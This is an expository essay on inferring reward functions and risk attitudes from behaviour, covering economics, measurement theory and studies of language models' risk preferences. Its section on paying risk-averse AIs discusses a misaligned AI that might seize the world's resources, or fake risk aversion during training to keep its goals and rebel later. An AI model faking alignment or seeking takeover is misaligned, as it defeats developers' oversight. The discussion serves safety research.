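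Critics reply that the three strange pairs may be close to the shortest without being the shortest. Each of them contains the policy, and perhaps the shortest way to write down a person's policy is to state what she really wants and how she goes about getting it. The sensible pair would then be slightly shorter than the strange ones, and a strict search for the simplest pair would find it.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this, because a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from mistakes. These are good reasons to think the sensible pair is complicated,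 but the argument works only if the pair is more complicated than human behaviour, which is complicated too. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, and the critics are right that they have not established it.

The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because whether its two minus signs make it less simple than the original depends on the programming language. Many engineers state their tasks as minimisation problems, and in a language built around that habit the reversed pair could be the shorter one. A difference of a few symbols is too small to be evidence of whether someone likes money.

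Critics also object that the argument would undermine simplicity in physics. We could describe the universe with an empty starting state and a single law under which everything happens exactly as it did. If physicists can still use simplicity to find better laws, perhaps observers can use it to find the right reward function. But physicists can test a simple law against events they haven't yet observed, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. All the pairs predict the same behaviour, so observing more of it couldn't favour one of them.

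Penalising slow programs does not solve the problem, because the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy.

Evidence from inside the agent might help. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand, although Bob has been betting confidently. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits both goals, though they are opposites. If Alice were a program, we could read the code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when her chances are good or poor. This works only if we know what the parts of the program stand for, and for a human Alice we would need to know the same about parts of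 her brain.

To find out what Alice wants, we would ordinarily watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. This sensible test assumes that people with full information usually get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because behaviour alone cannot support them. They think people must share many of these assumptions to agree as often as they do about each other's goals.

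Under Skalse and colleagues' test, the choice between planner–reward pairs is harmless for predicting what a person will do, because every pair that fits her policy predicts the same actions. The choice becomes harmful when a machine pursues the inferred reward function more effectively than she does. For example, a machine that adopted the reversed reward would work to make her poor.

### Sixteen coins at once or in two payments

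To infer an agent's attitude to risk, an observer has to assume something about its planner, and two natural assumptions are easy to confuse. Suppose one agent, the purse agent, ranks options by the average square root of the total number of coins it ends up with. Another, the payment agent, gets a reward equal to the square root of each payment and ranks options by its average total reward.

If every gamble leads to a single payment, the two agents always agree, so no number of such gambles can tell them apart.

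If each agent can choose between 16 coins at once and two payments of 8, with no risk involved, the purse agent is indifferent because it ends up with 16 coins either way. The payment agent prefers the split because it gets a reward of 4 from the single payment and 5.66 from the two smaller ones (2.83 each). It would even prefer the split to a single payment of 31 coins.

These choices reveal something about shape, unlike choices between single sure sums, because the payment agent compares total rewards, much as an agent choosing between gambles compares average utilities.

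We could also describe the purse agent as adding up rewards, if we let the reward for a payment depend on how much the agent already has. Its first 8 coins are then worth 2.83 and the next 8 only 1.17, for a total of 4. So it does not matter whether we call the purse agent's utility function or its reward function concave. The agents differ in whether earlier payments affect what a new one is worth.

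Gambles can show this difference too, if the agent already has some coins. Suppose each agent can choose between a sure 50 coins and an even chance of 150 or nothing. With an empty purse, both take the 50. With 1,000 coins in the purse, the payment agent still takes the 50, but the purse agent gambles, because the average of √1,150 and √1,000 (32.77) is greater than √1,050 (32.40).

### Inferring risk attitude and reward together

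Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that people are more like the purse agent. In their model, an agent chooses the policy with the highest average of

*U*(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_H),

where the *r*'s are its rewards at each of *H* steps. The reward function describes the agent's task, and the utility function *U* describes its attitude to risk. If *U* is a straight line, this is the usual model of inverse reinforcement learning. If nothing happens by chance, *U* makes no difference to behaviour as long as it is increasing.

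To check the model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their laboratory what they would do at each point in a five-step task with money rewards. Ten of them gave answers that depended on how much they had already collected, which is evidence that the payment agent does not describe those 10. But the sample was tiny, the choices were hypothetical, and dependence on past winnings does not show that *U* is concave.

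The theorems concern an observer who knows the reward function and wants to find *U*. Behaviour in one environment is generally not enough. Two utility functions can fit everything the agent does there, yet have no optimal policy in common once the probabilities or the rewards change. But an observer who knew all the optimal policies in every environment of a given size (at least three states, two actions and two steps) could work out *U* exactly, once its values at the lowest and highest possible totals are fixed. No one will ever have such data, but the result shows that the ambiguity comes from having too few environments.

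Inferring *U* and the reward function together is harder, and Lazzati and Metelli left it to future work. The coins show what an observer would need to infer both. The table lists four agents that fit their model.

| Reward for a payment of *x* | Utility of total reward *G* | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of 100 or 0 | 16 at once or 8 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | √*G* | 25 | Indifferent |
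| √*x* | *G* | 25 | Prefers the split |
| *x* | *G* | 50 | Indifferent |
| √*x* | *G*² | 50 | Prefers the split |

Gambles on single payments reveal only the combined effect of reward and utility, as gambles over money did in Alaoui and Penta's model. The agent in the last row has a concave reward function but is neutral to risk in single payments, because its convex utility function exactly offsets the concavity. When no risk is involved, choices between different ways of splitting payments depend on the reward function alone. An observer can therefore use these choices to find the shape of the reward function, and then use gambles to find the shape of *U*. As with the earlier experiments on time, this method would mislead the observer if people could save the coins.

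Researchers had tried to infer both parts before. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Majumdar and colleagues did so in 2017 in a restricted setting, where chance affects every action in the same way. Ratliff and Mazumdar based their 2020 method on prospect theory. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues measured risk by the average of the worst outcomes, and watched the agent in new environments chosen to narrow down its attitude to risk.

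In 2024 Cao and colleagues gave conditions under which an observer can recover an agent's utility functions and how it discounts the future. They apply utility to the reward at each step, as the payment agent does, whereas Lazzati and Metelli apply it to the total. If the observer takes coins as the reward and has seen only gambles on single payments, both approaches can lead to the same square-root utility. They will then give different predictions about whether the agent would prefer 16 coins at once or two payments of 8.

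## Attitudes to risk attributed to language models

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how text continues, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers can ask a model the same question fifty times, without it having any memory of its earlier answers, and can change one word or number at a time. They have offered models choices between gambles in this way, and have fitted the answers with the same formulas that economists use for people's choices.

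Suppose a language model's answer is that an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing is worth a sure 25 dollars. Square-root utility and underweighted probability would explain the answer equally well, as they would if a person had given it. The model could also have no stable ranking of gambles and have continued the text as a cautious person might have written it.

A gamble with two nonzero prizes would distinguish between the first two explanations. To test the third, the observer can keep the sums and probabilities fixed and change the wording. A model that copies whatever text the question resembles should change its answer when the new wording resembles different text, whereas a utility function for money implies the same choice under any wording. But a model might imitate one cautious person so consistently that it passes every test of this kind. Its choices would then have a concave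 representation in the full sense, and imitation would explain why they do.

### When the formula decides the answer

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices built from three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the sums were gains or losses, whether the chooser saw probabilities or a list of past results, and whether the models had to explain their choices. Each model answered every version ten times.

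They then fitted prospect theory with four parameters. A gain of *x* has the value *x*^σ, so the value curve is concave when σ is below 1. The parameter γ distorts the probabilities unless it equals 1, λ multiplies the value of losses, and β measures how reliably the chooser takes the option with the higher value.

When every outcome is a loss, doubling λ (the weight on losses) has exactly the same effect on choices as doubling β (how reliably the agent chooses the option it prefers). Ge and colleagues therefore left λ out of their main fit and used one β for gains and another for losses. The versions with and without λ fitted the answers about equally well, but their parameter estimates were very different for people who saw the probabilities.

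| Version of prospect theory | σ for the human subjects | γ for the human subjects |
|---|---|---|
| With λ and a single β | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| With separate β for gains and losses | 0.87 | 0.79 |

If people weighted probabilities at their stated values, a 50% chance of $100 would be worth less than a cent on the first curve and about $45 on the second. From the same answers, an observer could report either that people's utility is flat almost from the first dollar or that they are close to risk-neutral.

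GPT-5.1 has an estimated σ of 0.87, which gives a concave utility curve, while Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, has a σ of 1.33, which gives a convex one. Both fits are almost perfect, but three pairs of gambles put few limits on the curve of a model that nearly always repeats its choice, because any curve that ranks the chosen gamble higher in each pair would fit. Ge and colleagues advise reading the parameters as rough comparisons.

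The main finding comes from comparing choices directly, so it doesn't depend on either formula and would still hold under a different theory. Models trained for mathematical reasoning chose much as if they were maximising the average payoff, and reordering or rewording the options hardly affected their choices. Conversational models were much more sensitive to both changes.

Estimates of curvature differ between studies. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) puts the exponent σ mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for the models that prospect theory fits reliably, which is close to a square root. Ge and colleagues found values between 0.79 and 0.93 for the frontier models they tested when the models saw the probabilities. The studies used different models and questions, so the two ranges don't contradict each other, but neither gives the curvature for language models in general.

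In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), the version of prospect theory that fitted best had an extra term that pushes a model towards or away from gambling regardless of the sums. A push away from gambling can look like concave utility. An observer can tell the two apart by offering a choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100 or 90. A model that maximises the expected value of any increasing utility function, concave or not, would take the gamble, but a model with a general reluctance to gamble might sometimes refuse it.

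Some experiments include questions that can separate curvature from probability weighting. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked models to compare a 30 per cent chance of $200, and otherwise $100, with a list of sure sums. The gamble is worth about $126 to the square-root agent and $109 to the linear agent that squares probabilities, so when offered the sure $112 on the list, the square-root agent gambles and the linear agent takes the money. Liu and colleagues fitted curvature and weighting together, although their estimates still assume that a single curvature and a single weighting describe the model throughout.

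### Changing the words, the stakes and the recipient

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured certainty equivalents without fitting a utility function. In their basic question, a model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure sum of 5 to 15 tokens. They asked each version of the question 50 times. The sure sums were whole numbers, so a model that gambles when offered a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 has a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral.

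OpenAI's full-size models became steadier and moved towards risk neutrality over time, with certainty equivalents rising from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues then tried 37 rewordings of the question and 31 added sentences on four recent models. The answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed, but Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the guaranteed amounts together or one at a time.

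Researchers suspect that newer models' attitudes to risk stay steady when a question is reworded because the models calculate the average payoff, which doesn't depend on the wording. Older models came closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the options together or reasoned before answering. This supports the explanation, since both conditions make the average easier to calculate.

Even a risk-neutral answer to these questions doesn't settle the shape of the utility function. An agent whose utility is the square of its tokens, and who gives an even chance a weight of 1/4, also values the gamble at exactly 10. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to separate attitude to risk from marginal utility. They argue that if a model maximises the average number of tokens, and nothing suggests that tokens grow more valuable as they accumulate, the model is most naturally read as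 risk-neutral. This is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about the value of tokens that can't be drawn from the choices alone.

Their more informative experiment used gambles in dollars. Each gamble had an equal chance of paying 50% or 150% of its average payoff, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table gives the approximate share of the average payoff that each model would give up to avoid the gamble.

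| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 per cent of neutral throughout.

The rising shares rule out several descriptions of the four larger models. An agent whose utility is a power of the prize gives up the same share at every stake (6.7 per cent for the square root), as does an agent with linear utility that always gives an even chance the same weight. Constant absolute risk aversion predicts too steep a rise, because an agent that gives up 5 per cent at $10 would give up nearly half at $1,000.

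A language model that becomes more cautious as the stakes rise could have a utility function whose relative risk aversion rises slowly. It could also have a power utility function of total wealth and answer as someone who already has savings. Or it could be imitating people, who Holt and Laury found in 2002 become more cautious as real stakes rise. An observer could test the second explanation by stating a bank balance in the question. If wealth explains the pattern, a model told that it has a hundred million dollars should be nearly risk-neutral about gambles that made it cautious before.

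Two models' certainty equivalents varied with who received the tokens. Opus 5's was 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a human. Kimi K3's figures were 9.60, 9.18 and 7.76. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer for every recipient. A utility function of tokens alone cannot produce the differences seen in Opus 5 and Kimi K3. But the experimenters had asked the models to estimate what the recipient would prefer, so the lower figures for humans may reflect a belief that people are cautious.

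Realistic scenarios introduce considerations other than quantity. In one, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14. If only the quantities matter, this looks like extreme risk aversion, but Opus 5 wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Offering it a choice between a sure 14 and a sure 34 would test this explanation. If it still chooses the 14, no increasing function of independence describes its preferences, and its earlier choice was not evidence of concavity. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect what caused the choice, which is another reason to offer the second one.

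### Utilities fitted to stated preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined models' stated preferences over many scenarios rather than sums of money. A single utility function described these preferences increasingly well as models became more capable. The paper also examined whether the fitted utilities obeyed expected utility theory.

An observer could first build a utility scale for sure outcomes, for instance from how inconsistently the model chooses between them, and then check whether averages on that scale predict the model's choices between gambles. This is a stronger test than the fit of a curve. If the predictions succeed, two kinds of evidence agree on the spacing of the utilities, and the observer has had to assume only that inconsistent choices reflect closeness in utility. A mismatch would also be informative, but it could come from a dislike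 of risk, from probability weighting or from a wrong assumption about inconsistency.

Mazeika and colleagues say their work bears on whether models parrot opinions or have value systems of their own. Consistency is stronger evidence against random parroting than against imitation of a consistent speaker, for the reason given above.

Models' ratings don't always match their choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), some form of prospect theory best described the choices of eight out of nine models. Loss aversion was weak, with λ between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. Yet when the models rated outcomes one at a time, they rated gains and losses asymmetrically. Anyone using ratings as a riskless scale, as economists have done with people's judgements, would have to explain why the asymmetry disappears when the model chooses.

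### What training and internal measurements add

With a person, the observer can only guess where an attitude to risk came from. With a model, he may have trained it himself.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to be risk averse when the stakes were low. Their target was constant absolute risk aversion with an index of 0.01 per dollar, which makes an even chance of $100 or nothing worth about $38. They then tested the model on gambles over astronomical sums and found that the risk aversion partly carried over.

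In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train models towards the same target using a written description of a character. The description included the formula and sentences such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model given the description served as teacher, and a student without the description was trained to produce similar text. The training questions were open-ended, and none presented a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities. They used this method on two Qwen and two Gemma models, and compared the students with models trained directly on the menus.

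In some later tests, the model had to act through a software tool, and in others, words such as "likely" replaced the numbers. On four such tests of risk aversion, the best Qwen students made the target choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for the models trained on menus. On Gemma, menu training did as well or better. When the models had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, those trained on menus often answered in the format they had practised and staked everything on the gamble.

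This kind of observation separates a learned way of answering from a broader disposition. Both would have looked like the same concave utility function on the original menus. The observation also shows that an observer can know the training target without knowing what the model learned. One Gemma student answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question close to the target's point of indifference.

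Even a successful test may not determine the shape of the utility function. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and chooses between two gambles. The first carries a 14 per cent chance of losing it all and otherwise gains $28,000. The second carries a 22 per cent chance of losing it all and otherwise gains $890,000. With a risk-aversion index of 0.01 per dollar, the target agent picks the first, because the possible loss matters so much more than the gains. A model that follows the rule "avoid the worst outcome" gives the same answer. Their answers differ when the stakes are smaller. The target agent prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 99 per cent chance of $10, while a model following the rule chooses the 99 per cent chance of $10.

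If a training objective does mention resources, an observer can learn from it a cause of the agent's behaviour that isn't visible in its choices. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents for which running out of resources is final. Suppose an agent starts with no coins, gets one unit of reward per coin, and will earn another 60 coins later if it has any left after this round. A sure 40 coins is then worth 100 in total, while an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 80 on average, so the agent takes the 40. Its reward is linear in coins, and its caution comes from the risk of running out. An observer who knows this can predict that the caution will vanish once the agent's future income is safe. The same method doesn't work for language models, because the students in the character experiment learned to match a teacher's text and received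 no money.

Measurements of a model's internal activity may also provide evidence of its attitude to risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) matched patterns in a model's choices to patterns in this activity, and used the match to push the choices towards or away from risk. Neither expected utility theory nor a standard form of prospect theory reproduced the study's map of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's choices among gambles with three outcomes.

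Such steering is evidence that something inside the model affects how it handles gambles, but it doesn't show whether that feature represents the value of money, the weight given to probabilities, or the manner of a cautious speaker. An experimenter could learn more by repeating the two-prize questions on a steered model. If steering changes the curvature of the utility function but not the probability weights, the feature is probably something like a valuation of money. If steering also makes the model hesitant about matters that don't involve money, the feature more likely represents a cautious speaker's manner.

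Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training GPT-4o on 32 examples of risk-averse choices was enough to make it choose cautiously and describe itself as risk averse. The description was accurate about the choices but did not identify their cause.

### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

These distinctions matter in practice because some people want to build AI systems with concave utility. Yass (2024) argues in *All About Concave and Convex Agents* that agents with concave utility for resources are easier to bargain with, since they care less about getting everything and dislike gambling what they have. Yass defines concavity by choices between gambles. He is unsure which kind of agent AI training will produce. Good uses of resources run out, which favours concavity, but designers may raise the rewards for later, harder improvements to keep an agent working, which favours convexity.

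The most detailed proposal is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. They consider an AI that has goals its developers did not intend and could try to seize control of the world's resources. If it is risk-neutral and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of success, it would cooperate only if offered more than half of those resources. If it has constant absolute risk aversion with an index of 0.01 per dollar, and thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough.

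Thornley and MacAskill state that utility differences imply only facts about preferences between gambles. They argue that diminishing marginal utility therefore doesn't imply that an AI will work less hard as it grows richer, as critics might expect, and that developers can train an AI to work equally hard at any level of wealth. This part of the proposal requires only that the AI's choices follow a certain pattern. The same is true of using a model to make decisions when it has already been tested on that kind of decision at those stakes.

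But the pattern has to hold at the stakes that matter, and a single reply about $100 is almost no evidence that it does. The table shows three agents that all value an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25. Each must choose between a 50 per cent chance of an enormous prize *W* and a 51 per cent chance of a payment, and gets nothing if the chosen gamble fails.

| Agent | Smallest payment that wins its cooperation |
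|---|---|
| Square-root utility | 96% of *W* |
| Linear utility, probabilities squared | 96% of *W* |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, index 0.0244 | about $161 |

The first two agents are cautious for different reasons, but the price is the same for both. The first and third both have concave utility, yet their prices differ vastly. The proposal needs a utility function that levels off, and concavity alone does not guarantee this. One further question, about an even chance of $10,000, would distinguish the square-root agent, which values it at $2,500, from the last agent, which values it at about $28.

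By this measure, existing models are far from the target without special training. Sonnet 5 would accept a guaranteed $7.6 million or so in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The agent with an index of 0.01 would accept any guaranteed amount above $5,000,069.

Nobody can safely test an AI by offering it a real chance to take over the world, so advocates of training AIs to be risk averse have to infer what it would do from choices they can observe. That inference requires a claim about what produces the choices, which Thornley and MacAskill supply. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, values each one equally, and knows that each costs the same however many it buys. If it is minimally rational, it will be risk neutral in money. So if training makes it risk averse in money, one of these conditions must have changed, and they think it is most likely what the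 AI wants. Its caution would then come from its goals and carry over to new situations.

This argument might not apply to an AI that understands its training. Such an AI might take the sure payment to keep its original goal for later, since gambling would lead its developers to modify it. All its choices in training would then fit the concave function. Thornley and MacAskill accept that such an AI may well emerge and would rebel if it got the chance. The failure with free allocations of a budget suggests a less sinister possibility, that training changes only how a model answers one type of question.

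Critics also worry that a cautious AI might wait until it was almost certain to succeed, when no small payment would tempt it. They add that it might be too cautious to make deals with humans at all, since admitting to unintended goals is itself a risk.

Advocates of training AIs to be risk-averse can fairly reply to the demand for certainty that they don't need the exact curve, because an AI with an index ten thousand times smaller would still accept about $3.94 million. Developers can train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes up to $100,000, and success on the larger prizes would be some evidence about still larger stakes. Thornley and MacAskill also think that models can learn risk aversion quickly, perhaps before they understand enough to fake it. They offer the proposal as one defence among several, for AIs that are not yet sure of winning.

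The experiments so far support part of this. Training can make a model choose cautiously, and the caution sometimes persists when the stakes, resource or format changes. It also fails in ways that the original questions would not have revealed, so a developer who relies on it has to keep looking for the conditions where it fails. If an AI might be choosing cautiously only because someone is watching, more questions of the same kind won't help. The developer would need evidence from inside the model that it values resources the same way when it believes the choice is real.

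## Criteria for separating meaningful questions from idle ones

A developer who asks what lies behind a model's cautious choices assumes that the question has an answer. Someone who accepts only choices as evidence may reply that it doesn't. Economists and philosophers have proposed general tests for settling such disputes, but the tests sometimes give different results. Trying them on an example about belief instead of utility is helpful because most people feel sure that there is a fact about what someone believes.

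### Two descriptions of the same bets

Fay trades tickets on tomorrow's weather. Rain tickets pay a dollar if it rains, and dry tickets pay a dollar if it doesn't. She always values one rain ticket the same as two dry tickets. Two descriptions fit this preference. In the steady description, she thinks rain has a probability of 2/3, and a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather. In the taxi description, she thinks rain has a probability of 1/2, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her when it rains, because she needs a taxi then.

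Utility is state-dependent when the same outcome is worth more in some states than in others, as money is under the taxi description. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a general recipe for pairing such a utility function with new probabilities. It starts with probabilities *p* and a utility function *u*, picks other probabilities *c* that are positive wherever *p* is, and multiplies the utility of every outcome in a given state by *p*/*c* for that state. When we average these utilities using *c*, the *c* cancels and we get the original expected utility. For Fay, the multipliers are (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3 for rain and (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 for dry weather, so a dollar is worth twice as much in the rain.

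Further bets will not distinguish the two descriptions, even after Fay learns more. Suppose the barometer falls, which is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. Her probability of rain should rise from 2/3 to 4/5 on the steady description and from 1/2 to 2/3 on the taxi description. On both descriptions, one rain ticket is now worth four dry tickets to her.

The observers disagree about what Fay believes, but they agree about concavity. If each additional dollar adds less utility, that remains true after the recipe multiplies the same utility curve by one constant for rain and another for dry weather, because neither constant changes the curve's shape.

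### Surviving a change of scale

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Stevens classified measurement scales by which changes to their numbers are permitted. Patrick Suppes and other measurement theorists developed this idea into the criterion that a numerical statement is meaningful if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. Louis Narens has since developed formal theories of this kind of meaningfulness.

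| Type of scale | Permitted changes | Example | Does concavity survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Utility from choices between sure sums | No |
| Interval | Zero and unit | Celsius temperature, vNM utility | Yes |
| Ratio | Unit only | Length | Yes |
| Absolute | None | A count of people | Yes |

The criterion rules out some plausible claims, such as that a 20°C day is twice as hot as a 10°C day. The ratio is 2 in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

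However, the criterion doesn't specify which changes to permit. If we permit only formulas in which a dollar has the same utility in all weather, "Fay thinks rain is more likely than not" is true in every formula that fits her bets. If we also permit state-dependent utility, where a dollar's utility can vary with the weather, the statement is false in some formulas that fit. Savage's theorem, which derives a single set of probabilities from an agent's choices, permits only utility that doesn't depend on the state.

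Even measuring length requires choosing a format, such as addition or multiplication. Metres are additive, so rods of 2 and 3 metres laid end to end measure 5 metres. We could instead give a rod of *m* metres the number 10^*m*. The two rods would then measure 100 and 1,000, and together 100,000, which is the product. Elliott uses this example to argue that we can only say which features of a scale are meaningful once we have chosen a format.

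The choice of scale can also change the shape of a law. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance, so a graph of force in newtons against distance in metres is a straight line. If we instead measure distance on a scale where combining two distances multiplies their numbers, the graph for the same spring is logarithmic, which is concave. We therefore need a scale for each quantity before we can claim that one is concave in the other. Dollars are the natural scale for money because sums of money combine by addition, but people dispute the right scale for utility.

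Luce (2011), in *Inherent individual differences in utility*, argues that measurement theorists overlooked a choice of this kind for a century. They assumed that the utility of receiving two sums together is the total of their separate utilities. Theories of risk also multiply utilities, by probabilities or weights, so Luce allows a product term:

*U*(*x* and *y*) = *U*(*x*) + *U*(*y*) + δ*U*(*x*)*U*(*y*), where δ is 1, 0 or −1.

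If receiving two sums is the same as receiving their total, utility is linear in money when δ is 0, convex when δ is 1, and concave when δ is −1. In the concave case, two payments with a utility of 0.5 each have a utility of 0.75 together. Doubling every utility breaks the formula, because it then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the two payments together instead of 1.5, which is double 0.75. Luce infers that people with a δ of 1 or −1 have absolute utility scales, so we can meaningfully compare utilities between them.

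But the unit is fixed only because Luce fixed the size of δ. If δ can be any negative number, we can double the utilities and halve δ, and the formula gives 1 + 1 − 0.5, which is 1.5 as it should be. The comparison between people then depends on a convention about δ. Luce also acknowledges that no one has yet shown that people fall into these three types.

### When two formulas say the same thing

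In 2000, Lyle Zynda drew a radical conclusion from the freedom to choose a format. On the steady description, Fay's probabilities are 2/3 for rain, 1/3 for dry weather and 1 for certainty. Multiplying each by 9 and adding 1 gives 7, 4 and 10. These are not probabilities on any scale, since 7 and 4 don't add up to 10, but they work just as well if we change the rule for using them. For each kind of weather, we now multiply the payoff by the new number and then subtract the payoff once. A bet that pays *x* in rain and *y* in dry weather scores (7*x* − *x*) + (4*y* − *y*), or 6*x* + 3*y*. This is nine times its expected payoff, so the ranking of bets stays the same.

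Zynda argued that if we treat both sets of numbers as representing the same beliefs, we can count as real only what they share with every other set that would also represent them. He thought they share only the order in which a person ranks possibilities by likelihood. On this view, Fay thinks rain is more likely than dry weather, but there is no fact about how much more likely Fay thinks it is.

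Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this leaves too little. You would hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would need longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being aliens. They suggest that the size of the gap in confidence helps explain the difference. The gap can also affect the choice itself, since habit may decide between two events that seem almost equally likely but not between events that seem far apart in likelihood. On Zynda's view, we also could not say that one person is more confident of rain than another.

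Zynda's principle may leave even less than he thought. If state-dependent utility counts as a way of using the numbers, the taxi description also works, and on that description Fay does not think rain is more likely than dry weather. The descriptions then no longer all agree on which she thinks is more likely.

Elliott looks for a test that allows changes of notation without reducing beliefs to choices. Roughly, two theories have the same structure when they meet three conditions:

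1. Each independent part of one theory, such as beliefs or utilities, has a counterpart in the other.
2. A fixed rule converts the numbers for each part into the numbers for its counterpart, without consulting the other parts.
3. Descriptions matched in this way always give the same preferences.

Zynda's numbers pass the test because one rule, "multiply by 9 and add 1", converts every probability and leaves the utilities unchanged. The two descriptions of Fay fail it because the utility of a dollar must become 4/3 of its old value in rain and 2/3 of it in dry weather, and no rule can produce both numbers from the old value alone. So on Elliott's account, the observers attribute different states of mind to Fay, although they agree about every bet.

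Elliott also rejects the principle that only features shared by different numerical representations are real. It is a fact about two rods that their lengths in metres add up, even though their lengths on the multiplicative scale do not. Similarly, "twice as likely" can describe something real about Fay when we use ordinary probabilities, even if Zynda's numbers represent the same fact differently.

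Suppose an observer describes an agent that averages square roots as having squared utility, and then takes fourth roots before averaging. By the test, this is clearly the ordinary description in different notation, because raising each ordinary utility to the fourth power gives the observer's utility.

The test is less helpful with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed rewards. Changing the sign of every reward is a fixed rule, so the test treats "maximises the average reward" and "minimises the average of the negated reward" as the same description. Yet a machine that adopted the negated reward as its goal would work against the person. The test compares formulas, so something else must determine whether a high number stands for what a person wants or what she wants to avoid. Elliott accepts a related limit in the general version of the test, which needs a sensible way to match the things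 that two theories assign numbers to. An artificial match could make almost unrelated theories look alike, and Elliott relies on judgement to exclude it.

### Whether anything could refute it

Samuelson called a theorem meaningful if it was a hypothesis about empirical data that someone could conceivably refute, even if only under ideal conditions. Gilboa and colleagues describe two rules that economists adopted between the 1920s and the 1950s: the logical positivists' rule that every theoretical term must be related to something observable, and Karl Popper's rule that every theory must be open to refutation. Popper meant his rule to distinguish science from other kinds of thought, and did not hold that untestable claims were meaningless.

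Testability rules out theories that fit whatever happens, such as expected utility theory when the observer may redescribe outcomes without limit. It doesn't rule out either description of Fay, because both would be wrong if she started to demand three dry tickets for each rain ticket with no new information and no change in her need for money. But no bet can refute one description without refuting the other. Samuelson's definition applies to one hypothesis at a time, so here we have to apply it to the difference between two hypotheses.

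Observers never test a hypothesis about preferences on its own. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, point out that people face options such as "buy IBM if the broker recommends it". The analyst decides which states of the world and which outcomes these words stand for, so every test of expected utility theory also tests that decision.

Suppose Fay pays more for a ticket on "rain in the morning or the afternoon" than for one on "rain during the day". An analyst who treats these as one event will conclude that she violates expected utility theory. If she hasn't noticed that they are the same, her choices can still fit the theory over the events as she understands them. Blume and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Grabiszewski that in any finite problem, preferences that are complete, transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition fit expected utility theory under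 some choice of states and outcomes. Most of the theory's empirical content therefore comes from the analyst's assumptions about what the states and outcomes are.

Blume and colleagues respond by starting from the agent's own language. They treat options as instructions of the form "if *t*, then do *a*, otherwise do *b*", and derive the states and outcomes from how the agent ranks these instructions. In principle, a researcher can then test for expected utility without settling the states beforehand. They present this as a flexible framework to which researchers can add assumptions that experiments could reject.

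Views about what is observable also change. According to Gilboa and colleagues, textbooks often take a complete ranking of bundles as the data, but some economists say this assumes too much, because we see only what shoppers pick from their budgets. Others say it assumes too little, because people's choices vary and how often they pick each option carries information. An economist who accepts these frequencies as data can test claims about differences in utility that an economist who accepts only rankings would call empty.

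Dekel and Lipman add that refutation can't be the only test of a model. A model that was exactly right would have to be as complicated as the world, so strictly speaking almost every useful model is false. A model should be judged by whether its explanation depends on its false simplifications. Someone might keep using a simple model of risk aversion to explain why people buy insurance, even after it has failed elsewhere.

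### A wider range of choices

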